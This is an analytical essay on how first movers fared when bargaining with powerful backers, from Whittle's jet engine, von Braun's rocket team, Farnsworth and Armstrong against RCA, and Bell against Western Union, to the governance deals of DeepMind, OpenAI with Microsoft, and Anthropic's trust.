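Whittle's first engine ran on 12 April 1937, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain* (2006), which describes it racing out of control to 8,000 revolutions a minute before he could stop it. Unknown to Whittle, Hans von Ohain, a young physicist working for the German aircraft maker Heinkel, had run a test engine on hydrogen a month earlier, ending the seven-year lead that Whittle had held on paper.

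Power Jets was also short of money. According to Nahum's *World War to Cold War* (2002), the bank had raised only about £5,000 and did not take up its option to invest more. Sir Henry Tizard, a leading defence scientist, wrote a letter recommending the project to investors, hoping that private funding would mean fewer people knew about it. Power Jets also understood that it should not look for money abroad, so it could turn only to a few British investors and the British government.

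In July 1937 David Pye, an Air Ministry official, proposed paying Power Jets in stages. The company would get £1,000 for a report and for running the engine at up to 12,000 revolutions a minute, £2,000 for ten hours at up to 14,000, and £2,000 for ten hours at up to 18,000. The ministry would then buy the engine for £5,000 and let the company go on using it. Paying in stages was a sensible way to buy an unproven machine, but the ministry later cut the total offer from £10,000 to £5,000.

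In June 1939 Pye watched the engine run for 20 minutes at up to 16,000 revolutions a minute. From 1 July the state paid all of Power Jets' costs, and by the end of 1943 it had spent about £1.3 million on the company, more than sixty times what private investors had put in.

### How the design reached other companies

Power Jets had no factory that could make engines in quantity, so in 1940 the ministry chose the car maker Rover to produce them. Power Jets thought Rover should earn its profit from manufacturing, but Rover also wanted commercial rights. Encouraged by two officials, Rover's engineers secretly designed a simpler layout and presented it in February 1942. Whittle's team was furious, but the new layout was easier to build and became the basis of a successful Rolls-Royce engine.

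The government gave the design to other companies too. De Havilland, an aircraft company, received all of Power Jets' data and considerable help from government scientists. In less than two years it had an engine that produced 1,700 pounds of thrust, while the Rover-built engines were restricted to 1,000. Two de Havilland engines powered the first flight of the Meteor, Britain's first jet fighter, in March 1943. From 1941 the companies also shared their findings through a joint committee, which agreed to leave the question of patents until after the war.

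In October 1941 Britain sent a jet engine and drawings to General Electric in Massachusetts. *The U.S. Enters the Jet Age* (Kennedy, 2019), General Electric's own account, reports that the company ran its version on 18 April 1942, about six months later. Whittle visited that June under the name "Mr. Whitely" to help fix the engine's overheating. An American jet flew on 1 October, five months before Britain's Meteor.

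General Electric learned so quickly because it already made turbosuperchargers, which use exhaust gas to force more air into a piston engine and have many of the same parts as a jet engine. A first mover will overestimate its lead if it judges it by how long the invention took, because a skilled partner with the drawings can skip most of that work.

### The government takes Power Jets

By 1943 Sir Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, thought the state should own what it had paid for. That April, Whittle himself wrote to Cripps to recommend nationalising the whole gas turbine industry, but Cripps decided to nationalise only Whittle's company.

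The directors could not agree a price with Cripps. He told them that without an agreement he would take back the factory at Whetstone in Leicestershire and nearly all the equipment, which the state already owned. He would also move the staff to a new government company and leave Power Jets with its patents and other paper assets. The directors warned their shareholders that the company would then have to sit idle until the end of the war.

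Without a deal, Power Jets would therefore have had almost nothing, while the government would have done nearly as well as with one. The directors accepted £135,500. On 6 January 1944 the government announced the jet engine to the public, naming Whittle as its inventor, and told the directors about the nationalisation.

The outside investors got back a little more than three times their money, and Williams and Tinling received about £46,786 each. Whittle had waived his share. In 1948 the state gave him £100,000 on the recommendation of a royal commission that rewarded inventors, though no contract entitled him to it.

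Cripps wanted the new state company to be a serious research centre, and he merged it with the government's turbine laboratory. Whittle wanted it to design complete engines and make trial batches, but Rolls-Royce and de Havilland threatened to stop cooperating if it did. Shepherd, in *Whittle's Team Leave Jet Engine Industry*, a newspaper report from the spring of 1946, explains that the company had to solve other people's problems but could never produce a finished engine of its own. Whittle resigned in January 1946, and sixteen of his engineers followed. In July the company became a government department.

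### Whether officials gave Whittle too little or too much

Whittle's supporters have usually blamed the government. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he lost five critical years to official opposition. Nahum argues that the government helped him. The ministry revived a discontinued scheme to send Whittle to Cambridge University, gave him an extra year there, and then assigned him to special duties so that he could work on the engine full time. The six-hour limit was a formality. In Nahum's view, officials were too patient with a company that could not manage large-scale development, and should have moved the work to an established engine maker much sooner.

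Nahum's view has some support from Whittle's colleagues. G.B.R. Fielden, one of Whittle's best engineers, thought the design that Rover received was mechanically incomplete, and he described Power Jets as suspicious of all outsiders. In a review of Hermione Giffard's book *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, Russell credits Nahum with showing how much official support Whittle had.

*Thesis on the development of the jet engine*, published by Britain's Institution of Mechanical Engineers, answers the revisionists by arguing that the founding of Power Jets spurred the government's laboratory into its own turbine work. The dates fit, since the laboratory began its programme in 1937, the year after the company was formed.

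Nahum is convincing about the money, at least from 1939 on. Private investors had put in little more than £20,000 and would never have supplied the other £1.3 million. But that £1.3 million is also why Cripps could dictate terms. A first mover can receive generous support for years and still lose everything it wanted to control, because the supporter ends up owning the factory.

Von Ohain's case suggests that a rich private backer might not have helped Whittle keep control either. Heinkel paid for von Ohain's work and flew the world's first jet aircraft on 27 August 1939. The German air ministry then gave most of its support to two established engine makers, BMW and Junkers. Von Ohain got modest pay rises and, after the war, a cheque for several hundred thousand Reichsmarks, which were worthless by then. Fielden thought Whittle could have kept a useful role as an independent consultant. That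 would have given him influence over several companies' engines, but no veto.

### The Berlin rocket club

Unlike Power Jets, a club of German rocket enthusiasts had no contract and no company to sell when it approached the German Army in 1932.

The *Verein für Raumschiffahrt* (Society for Space Travel) had about 500 members at its peak. In 1930 it rented an abandoned ammunition depot in Berlin for ten marks a year, and within about a year of starting flights it had launched more than 80 small liquid-fuelled rockets. Then it lost its donors and many of its members because of the Depression. Rudolf Nebel, who ran the launch site, wrote a report for the army on using rockets as long-range artillery.

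Army officers visited and asked for records of thrust, fuel consumption and temperature, but the club had none. The army still offered 1,367 marks for a rocket that could reach 3,000 metres and release a flare. *Endlich verortet*, a German study of the army's test site at Kummersdorf, dates the secret demonstration to 22 June 1932. The rocket rose a few hundred feet, veered sideways and crashed, and the army refused to pay.

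The visits had shown the officers which members were worth hiring, including Wernher von Braun, a 20-year-old engineering student. The historian Michael Neufeld explains in the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019) that officers arranged for him to start a secret physics dissertation on liquid-fuelled rockets in late 1932. The army later recruited other members, so it got the club's most valuable asset, its people, without buying anything from the club.

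Nebel found another customer in January 1933, when the city of Magdeburg agreed to pay 25,000 marks for a rocket that would carry a passenger. The project's promoter hoped it would prove that people live on the inside of a hollow Earth. The test rockets had little success, and the state soon ended any chance of finding a better customer. The authorities closed the Berlin site in September 1933, supposedly over an unpaid water bill. The club dissolved in January 1934, and the Nazi government banned private rocket experiments that year.

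Von Braun gained far more money by joining the army, partly because two branches of the armed forces wanted his work. When the air force offered five million marks towards a new research centre, an angry general pledged six million from the army. But he did not gain control. In March 1944 the Gestapo arrested von Braun, apparently for saying at a party that the war was lost and that the real task was to build a spaceship. Later that year the SS, the Nazi Party's paramilitary force, put one of its own generals in charge of the V-2, the missile von Braun's team had developed.

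Von Braun was also part of a programme that used concentration camp prisoners to build the missiles. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 prisoners' deaths to the V-2, twice the number of people it killed as a weapon.

### What the rocket team obtained in 1945

When Germany collapsed, von Braun's team had a working missile, a hidden archive of technical documents, and several governments interested in its knowledge, none of which the club had in 1932. The Soviet Union and France also recruited German rocket engineers. The team's military chief, Walter Dornberger, promoted the V-2 to the British, but Library of Social Science's *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team" and America's Military-Industrial Complex* notes that the British were more interested in putting him in prison. It also quotes an interrogator named Jessel, who called the team "mercenaries who want to sell their weapon."

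The Americans learned where the documents were without paying, by tricking one of the few people who knew into revealing the place. The US Army also ordered more than 100 V-2s and trainloads of parts to be shipped home, according to the National Museum of the United States Army's *Early Army Space Innovation*, but it still needed people who could explain them.

The first terms were modest. The contracts lasted one year and families stayed behind in Germany, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The first list, completed on 2 August 1945, had 124 names. The American colonel in charge had agreed to take about twenty more people than his orders allowed, which suggests that the Germans had some bargaining power even as prisoners.

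The Defense Department kept the Nazi records of Wernher von Braun and his fellow German rocket engineers largely hidden until the 1980s. Von Braun and several colleagues went on to launch the first American satellite and design the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. The engineers had jobs, protection and eventually great influence, but the US government decided what the rockets were for.

The deal worked for the team because its members' know-how was hard to seize and other countries wanted it. It was much worse for survivors of the camps, who saw men connected with those crimes face no public reckoning for decades. As Neufeld says, the extent of von Braun's personal responsibility is debatable. But a first mover's success in bargaining is not evidence that it deserved to succeed.

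### Farnsworth and RCA

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which dominated American radio in the 1930s, had to rely on money, engineers and lawyers because, as a private company, it could not ban television research or conscript an inventor's staff.

Philo Farnsworth applied for a television patent in January 1927 and transmitted an image by fully electronic television in San Francisco that September, when he was 21. In April 1930 he showed his laboratory to Vladimir Zworykin, a television engineer about to join RCA. Farnsworth's backers hoped the visit would lead to a deal. Zworykin learned how Farnsworth built his camera tube and had copies made. Farnsworth had run into the disclosure paradox, but the Patent Office granted his main patent that August, so RCA could copy the tube but was not free to sell it.

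In 1931 RCA reportedly offered $100,000 for Farnsworth's company and his services. He refused and worked with Philco, a large radio manufacturer, for two years. RCA then claimed that Zworykin had invented the disputed system first, in 1923. The Patent Office decided for Farnsworth in 1934, and RCA lost its appeal in 1936. Meanwhile Farnsworth made agreements with other companies, including the telephone company AT&T. RCA now faced a valid patent that it could not buy cheaply or design around.

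In 1939 RCA, which usually collected royalties rather than paying them, agreed to pay $1 million over ten years, plus royalties, to license Farnsworth's television patents. By the standards of these cases, this was a clear victory for the first mover, but it came late. The United States stopped making television sets during the Second World War, and Farnsworth's main patent expired in 1947, when fewer than one American home in a hundred had a television. The conglomerate ITT bought his company in 1949 after it ran into financial trouble, and he died in 1971 with little money.

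The licence also gave Farnsworth no say over how television developed or was used. RCA made the sets, owned a national broadcasting network and had far more influence over technical standards than he did.

### Armstrong and RCA

Edwin Armstrong was in a better position than Farnsworth. Earlier radio inventions had already made him rich, and one had made him RCA's largest individual shareholder. He also knew RCA's president, David Sarnoff, well. In December 1933 he received patents on wide-band frequency modulation (FM), a way of broadcasting with much less static. RCA let him test it from the Empire State Building, then asked him in 1935 to remove his equipment to make room for television.

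Armstrong built his own station in New Jersey with his own money and licensed FM to other manufacturers. In 1940 RCA offered him $1 million for a licence with no further royalties. He refused because his other licensees were paying a percentage of their sales. RCA then said it had its own FM system and paid him nothing, although it used FM for the sound in its television sets. In 1945 the government moved FM to a different part of the radio spectrum, which made several hundred thousand existing receivers useless. Armstrong blamed RCA's influence, but the regulator said it wanted to avoid interference.

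He sued RCA in 1948. His basic patents expired in 1950 with the case still unresolved, and he spent much of his fortune on legal costs. He died by suicide in early 1954. Later that year his widow, Marion, settled with RCA for about $1 million. Prices had nearly doubled since 1940, so the settlement was worth roughly half the offer he had refused. She kept suing the other companies and won the last case, against Motorola, in 1967.

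Armstrong's wealth and his other buyers let him refuse RCA's offer in 1940, but they did not make RCA pay him in time. His refusal was still reasonable given what he knew, because a royalty-free license for a company of RCA's size could have led his other licensees to demand the same terms.

### Bell's company and Western Union

Alexander Graham Bell had almost no lead. His lawyer filed the telephone patent on 14 February 1876, the same day that another inventor, Elisha Gray, filed a notice of a similar idea. Bell received the patent on 7 March, three days before he first transmitted an understandable sentence.

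Bell's assistant later said that Bell's backers had offered the patent to the telegraph company Western Union for $100,000 and been refused, but the evidence for this offer is thin. Western Union had certainly changed its mind about telephones by the end of 1877. It set up a rival company with Gray's patents and a better transmitter by Thomas Edison, and it already had offices and wires across the country. Bell's company was small and its product was only a year old, so Western Union should have beaten it easily.

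Bell's company sued one of Western Union's agents in 1878. As the evidence came in, Western Union's own lawyer concluded that Bell would probably win. Western Union was also fighting the financier Jay Gould, who was building a competing telegraph network and had begun working with local Bell companies. On 10 November 1879 the two sides settled:

- Western Union left the telephone business for the life of the patents and handed over its network of about 56,000 telephones.
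- Bell's company got the rights to Western Union's telephone patents, including Edison's transmitter.
- In return it paid Western Union 20% of its telephone rental income for 17 years and stayed out of the telegraph business.

Bell's company thus gave up money to gain control, the reverse of what usually happened to the other first movers. It kept its monopoly until the patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Thousands of independent companies then entered the market, and by 1907 they had about half of the country's telephones.

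Bell himself did not keep control. He had given nearly all his shares to his wife when they married in 1877, and by the time of the settlement Boston investors were running the company. He became rich and moved on to other research. An inventor could win every patent case and still lose control to the investors who paid the legal fees.

### What an enforceable patent adds

A patent helped these first movers only if they could enforce it against the company or state they were dealing with. Bell could ask a court to shut down Western Union's telephones, so Western Union risked losing them if it made no deal. Whittle could not do this to the RAF, because his original patent had lapsed and the Crown could use the later ones freely. The rocket club had no patent it could enforce against an army.

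How much a patent covers also matters. Bell's patent covered a general method of sending speech by electricity, so anyone using Edison's better transmitter still needed Bell's permission. Curtiss, by contrast, could prolong the Wright brothers' lawsuit by changing his aircraft's controls.

Delay usually helps the richer side. American patents then lasted 17 years from the date of grant. Suppose a patent has five years left, sales are 100 a year, and a fair royalty is 5%. The patent is worth at most 25 to its owner. If the infringing company thinks it has an even chance of winning in court, it has little reason to offer much more than 12.5, and it may offer less to an owner who cannot pay lawyers for five years. Bell's company settled with more than 13 years left. Farnsworth's licence came with eight years left, and several of those years were lost to the war.

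Even a good patent gives a first mover limited power to restrict a technology. A patent publishes the method, expires, and applies only in the country or countries for which it was granted. Its holder can ask a court to stop an infringer, but a licence like Farnsworth's gives up that power over the licensee in exchange for payment. A first mover that wants to veto particular uses has to write that veto into the licence.

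### The cases side by side

| | Lead time | Legal protection | Counterparty's money | Possible buyers | Payment | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whittle and Power Jets | Seven years on paper; none by 1937 | First patent lapsed; Crown could use later ones freely | Almost total from 1939 | One in practice | £135,500 for the company; £100,000 award to Whittle | Lost by 1946 |
| Berlin rocket club, 1932 | About three years before the army's first flights | None that bound the army | Little; the army refused to pay | The army and, briefly, a city | Nothing from the army | Lost; private tests banned |
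| Von Braun's team, 1945 | Up to ten years | None | Total | Several governments | One-year contracts, then long careers | Influence, but no veto |
| Farnsworth and RCA | About four years | Strong patent, upheld in 1934 | None before the licence | Several companies | $1 million plus royalties to his company | No say over RCA's use |
| Armstrong and RCA | Several years | Strong patents, but slow courts | Little; he paid for FM himself | Several companies | About $1 million from RCA, after his death | Licensed others; could not stop RCA |
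| Bell's company and Western Union | Hours at the Patent Office | Broad patent with 13 years left | None | Few at first | Kept 80% of telephone rental income | Company kept it until 1893–94; Bell did not |

In these six cases, the length of the first mover's lead was a poor predictor of what it kept. Bell's company had the shortest lead and the best outcome. Legal protection and financial independence from the counterparty were better predictors, though Armstrong had both and still fared badly. Having several buyers helped von Braun's team and Farnsworth get paid, but gave neither control.

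Six cases are too few to show how often early deals fail, and famous losers are over-represented among them. When Whittle died in 1996, Nahum writes, newspapers competed to tell the story of a genius whom officials had frustrated. An inventor who made a fair deal and lived comfortably on it rarely gets such attention, and a secret deal that worked may never become public.

The effect on the apparent failure rate can be large. Suppose 100 first movers make early deals and 20 of them lose control. If historians write about 15 of those 20 and only 5 of the other 80, three-quarters of the deals in their histories will be failures, although the true figure is one in five. Nobody has a complete list of real early deals, so the actual failure rate could be much higher than the one in five assumed here.

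## AI companies and their corporate backers

Frank Whittle lost control of the jet engine largely because the state had paid for nearly everything. The founders of several AI companies foresaw a similar danger. They needed far more money than Whittle did, and most of it came from a few technology firms, so they tried to limit their backers' power when they made the deals. DeepMind asked Google for an ethics board. OpenAI put a nonprofit in charge and excluded Microsoft from its most advanced future technology. Anthropic raised money from rival investors and gave a trust the power to choose directors.

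### Why developers need a rich partner

Developers train a large AI model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and they need more chips to serve customers afterwards. Nvidia designs most of these chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the world's large-scale computing capacity and rent it out, and all three also build their own AI.

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory funded by donations. Elon Musk, one of its founders, testified in 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In August 2017 OpenAI's software beat an elite player at a video game. Another founder, Ilya Sutskever, told the court that the victory made them realise they would "need a big computer" to get further, according to Piedmont Exedra.

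Musk was willing to back a for-profit company but wanted control of it. Trial exhibits listed by techyes (2026) include a September 2017 proposal that would have given him 51.2% of the shares. Sutskever and a third founder, Greg Brockman, then told him the structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had argued that their ability to quit was their greatest power, but they thought a company close to AGI would matter much more than any individual in it. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) said Musk demanded either control or a merger into his car company, Tesla. He left the board in February 2018, and that December he told Sam Altman that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it."

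No donor was offering OpenAI billions of dollars. Microsoft and other backers would put in that much only as an investment that could earn a return (Fortune, 2025), so OpenAI had to create something they could invest in.

### Cash, cloud credit, chips and shares

The form of payment affects who can walk away. Suppose a large company offers the 40-person team $100 million:

- Cash: the team can buy computing power from anyone, and it keeps whatever it has not spent if the partnership ends.
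- Cloud credit: the team can spend it only with the partner. If they fall out, the unspent credit may be worthless, and the team has to move its data and software elsewhere. Credit is also cheap to give. If the partner can supply $100 million of computing for $60 million, the gift costs it only $60 million.
- Chips: the team can keep running its own chips during a dispute, but it needs a building and electricity for them. They lose value within a few years, and software written for one maker's chips takes work to move to another's.
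- Money for shares: the partner cannot ask for its money back, so the team is safe from a sudden withdrawal. But the partner keeps any votes or approval rights for as long as it holds the shares.

Real deals mix these forms. The spending commitments that the FTC staff found, for example, make an investor's cash work more like cloud credit.

At first, OpenAI could easily switch cloud providers. In 2016 it was using Amazon's cloud under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million, according to court filings read by GeekWire. When the contract came up for renewal, Altman negotiated a $50 million computing donation from Microsoft and switched. A year later Microsoft refused to supply computing for a much larger project because of the cost, so OpenAI took the project to Google. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, complained that OpenAI treated his company "like a bucket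 of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used for AI. OpenAI was in a good position because three rich companies could sell it much the same computing, and none of them had a say in what it did.

### DeepMind and its ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported price of $400 million to $650 million. The founders asked that Google not use their technology for weapons or surveillance and that an ethics board oversee it.

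In 2019, Hal Hodson reported in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* that Google and DeepMind had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before Google bought DeepMind. Hodson's source said the agreement gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. If so, this was an unusually strong right for a company selling itself outright. But the companies did not publish the agreement or name the board's members, so outsiders could not tell who was meant to enforce it. An early safety council reportedly met only once, in 2015, at Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk helped to found OpenAI a few months later.

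DeepMind's leaders then spent years trying to gain legal autonomy. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had wanted a nonprofit-like structure because they thought a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google refused, and DeepMind's managers told their staff that spring that the talks were over. By then DeepMind had little to bargain with, because Google already owned it and it could not pay its own bills. It had lost about £477 million in 2019 alone, and Google had written off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts.

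In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. Google DeepMind now builds Gemini, the company's main AI model. In 2024 about 200 of its employees signed a letter objecting to Google's reported military contracts, and *Time* reported that Google responded by citing its published AI principles. In February 2025 Google removed the pledge against weapons and surveillance from those principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement.

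Google absorbed DeepMind, although Hassabis gained influence. He runs a far larger laboratory than he could have paid for alone, and Google's most important products depend on his work. He may therefore have more practical say over AI than an independent founder with a small company. But he is an executive whom Google can replace, and the ethics board played no visible part in the decision on weapons.

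### What OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in 2019

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control. Investors' returns were capped, and the nonprofit would get anything above the cap. A 2018 draft of the terms warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and stated that the nonprofit's directors owed them no duties. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that the cap was much of a limit, since it was larger than the value of 90% of public companies. She expected the main return to come from selling cloud services.

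Microsoft also had reasons to accept unusual terms. Scott had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training models. Bill Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, but Nadella and Scott thought OpenAI's approach was more promising. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. It became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and got a commercial licence to its technology.

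Microsoft's licence from OpenAI excluded AGI. The contract, which became public during Musk's lawsuit, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Only OpenAI's board could declare that the company had built AGI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, Microsoft could not use OpenAI's research to build AGI on its own, and after such a declaration it would keep the earlier models but could lose access to everything developed later.

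In return, Microsoft got a veto over OpenAI's "Major Decisions", which included a merger or a change in the company's structure. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 shows that investors had to approve these decisions and that their votes were weighted by how much they had invested. Microsoft had supplied 85% of the money. Nadella later testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property and not control, Redmond Magazine (2026) reported. This was true of daily decisions, but OpenAI could no longer change its structure without Microsoft's consent.

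According to Quartz (2026), Microsoft's investments grew to $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. During the 2021 talks, Altman told Microsoft that OpenAI was "happy to move significantly from the term sheet" to make it commercially successful. Microsoft also won the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice-president, testified that the most-cited internal goal of 2022 was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman had called it important for securing further funding from Microsoft.

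Musk had already tweeted in 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft." Altman told him privately that OpenAI needed many billions of dollars to compete with DeepMind, and that getting the money from Microsoft required "the least compromise." The revenue target gives Musk's charge some support, since Microsoft's wishes were shaping a nonprofit's priorities. But OpenAI kept the right to sell its own models, which made it much less dependent on Microsoft after it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

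### The board fires Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors of the nonprofit dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Sutskever, one of the four, had written a report for the other directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Microsoft had no seat on the board, and Murati told the company about the dismissal only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out.

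By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Nadella announced on Sunday night that Microsoft was ready to hire them. Microsoft estimated that hiring the whole OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion. Hundreds of employees threatened to leave, and the directors reinstated Altman five days after dismissing him. Sutskever testified that he had changed his vote because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

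The directors had full legal authority to do what they did, but the company was worth little without its staff, who could quit. Microsoft already had a licence to the existing models, so if it had also hired the staff, it would have had most of OpenAI without buying it. In Nash's formula, Microsoft had an excellent fallback and the board had a terrible one. Events also went against the view that Brockman and Sutskever had put to Musk in 2017, because the employees turned out to have the most power through their ability to leave.

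While his return was still uncertain, Altman had consulted Microsoft about new directors. Nadella replied "No" about one candidate, and Scott replied "Strong strong no" about another. Nadella testified that he had opposed Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire's report from the trial. He said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The board was free to do so, but Microsoft had just offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees.

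### How the AGI clause disappeared

OpenAI's board never declared AGI. The definition would have been hard to apply, since people could argue for years about what counts as "most economically valuable work". A later agreement reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors. This test was easier to measure, but it delayed a safeguard against commercial control until OpenAI could generate those profits. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's changing versions.

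In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would replace its capped-profit structure. This was the first time Microsoft's veto mattered much. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that his company had "zero voting rights" on the board but that the restructuring needed its approval. A large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on OpenAI finishing the change by the end of 2025, so OpenAI stood to lose more from delay than Microsoft did.

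OpenAI (2025) announced the result on 28 October 2025. Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, valued at $135 billion, with no cap on its returns. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing needs, and either company could now work with others. An independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's models afterwards.

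In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) published new terms the two companies had agreed on, which no longer mentioned the definition or the process.

| Terms | Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | What Microsoft keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's board | The earlier models only |
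| From October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an expert panel verifies it | Access to models and products through 2032, including later ones; it loses exclusivity, its revenue share and access to secret research methods |
| From April 2026 | The published terms name nobody | A non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032, and a capped revenue share through 2030, whatever OpenAI achieves |

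The April announcement did not cover the secret research methods. Under the October terms, Microsoft's access to those methods ends in 2030 at the latest, or earlier if the panel verifies AGI, so a declaration of AGI could still end that access early.

Both companies gained from the April terms. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns by reselling OpenAI's models. OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, up to a cap, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. GeekWire, citing another outlet's report, puts the cap at $38 billion.

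By then OpenAI had much more bargaining power than in 2019. Its revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and it had suppliers besides Microsoft. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI while selling it capacity on Amazon's own chips. Microsoft hinted at disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft was also developing its own frontier models so that it would depend less on OpenAI. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, June 2026) described Microsoft as free to compete directly with OpenAI.

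OpenAI won back commercial freedom after teaching Microsoft what it knew, although the theory of the obsolescing bargain would predict that it steadily lost ground. It probably managed this because it kept producing better models that Microsoft wanted. But OpenAI used its bargaining power to get money, customers and computing, and gave up the one control right that would have kept Microsoft away from AGI.

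### What the nonprofit still controls

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, objected, and OpenAI changed the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the new company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own risk limits.

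The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the OpenAI Foundation owns only about a quarter of the business, slightly less than Microsoft does. The Foundation's power comes from special shares called Class N. The California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with OpenAI allows the Foundation's board to give up those shares, but the Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before consenting to a change that would end its sole right to appoint directors.

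These rights have an outside enforcer, which DeepMind's ethics board lacked. Their weakness is that many of the same people may sit on both boards, since Delaware required only two of the Foundation's directors to stay off the company's board and gave OpenAI a year to comply. The nonprofit may also have lacked staff, as Nadella testified that he knew of no full-time employees there before March 2026. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group of the restructuring's critics, still considered the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan, though contrary to the charity's mission, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

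Musk asked a court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI betray its charitable purpose. In January 2026 the judge found "considerable evidence" that Microsoft might have known of wrongdoing and sent that claim to trial, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. In May an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jurors therefore never considered the claim against Microsoft, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, and Fortune (2026) reports that the court dismissed that claim as well. The case produced much evidence about the partnership but no ruling on how far a backer may go in changing a nonprofit's purpose.

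### Anthropic's investors and its trust

Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Like OpenAI, Anthropic took money from cloud companies, but from several competing ones. By the end of 2025, Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google about $3 billion. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Court documents reported by *The New York Times* in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own no more than 15%, and had no voting rights, board seat or board observer.

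Having several investors protects a developer mainly against a threat from one of them. If a developer gets a third of its computing from each of three companies and one cuts it off, it loses a third of its capacity and can ask the other two for more. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so it has already done some of the work needed to switch between them. But this gives little protection if all the backers want the same thing, such as faster growth. Even investors without votes can influence a company that expects to need more of their money.

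Anthropic's other device is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in September 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, starting with one of five and rising in stages to a majority. The trust appointed its first director in 2024, and by April 2026 its appointees made up a majority of the board. The trustees also get advance notice of certain major decisions and choose their own successors.

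Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can change who runs the company, but only indirectly. It does not approve new models or customers. If the trustees dislike a decision, they have to persuade the directors they appointed or replace them, and those directors can then overrule or dismiss the chief executive.

Anthropic's announcement described a "failsafe" that lets a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power, but Anthropic did not give the percentages there. The failsafe matters because the founders, employees and voting investors might unite against the trustees. There is a reasonable case for having one, since otherwise nobody could stop a few unelected trustees from ruining the company.

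The employees could also get around the trust by leaving, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. A trust-appointed board that fired a popular chief executive would have to choose, as OpenAI's directors did, between reinstating the executive and risking the loss of much of the staff, whom several rich companies would be ready to hire.

### Hiring the team without buying the company

In March 2024, four months after it had prepared to hire OpenAI's staff during the crisis there, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up of about 70 people that made a chatbot. The hires included Suleyman, who had co-founded Inflection after leaving Google, and his co-founder Karén Simonyan. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from investors including Microsoft. Microsoft reportedly paid it about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. Inflection used the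 money to repay its investors with a modest profit, and carried on as a smaller business selling AI to companies.

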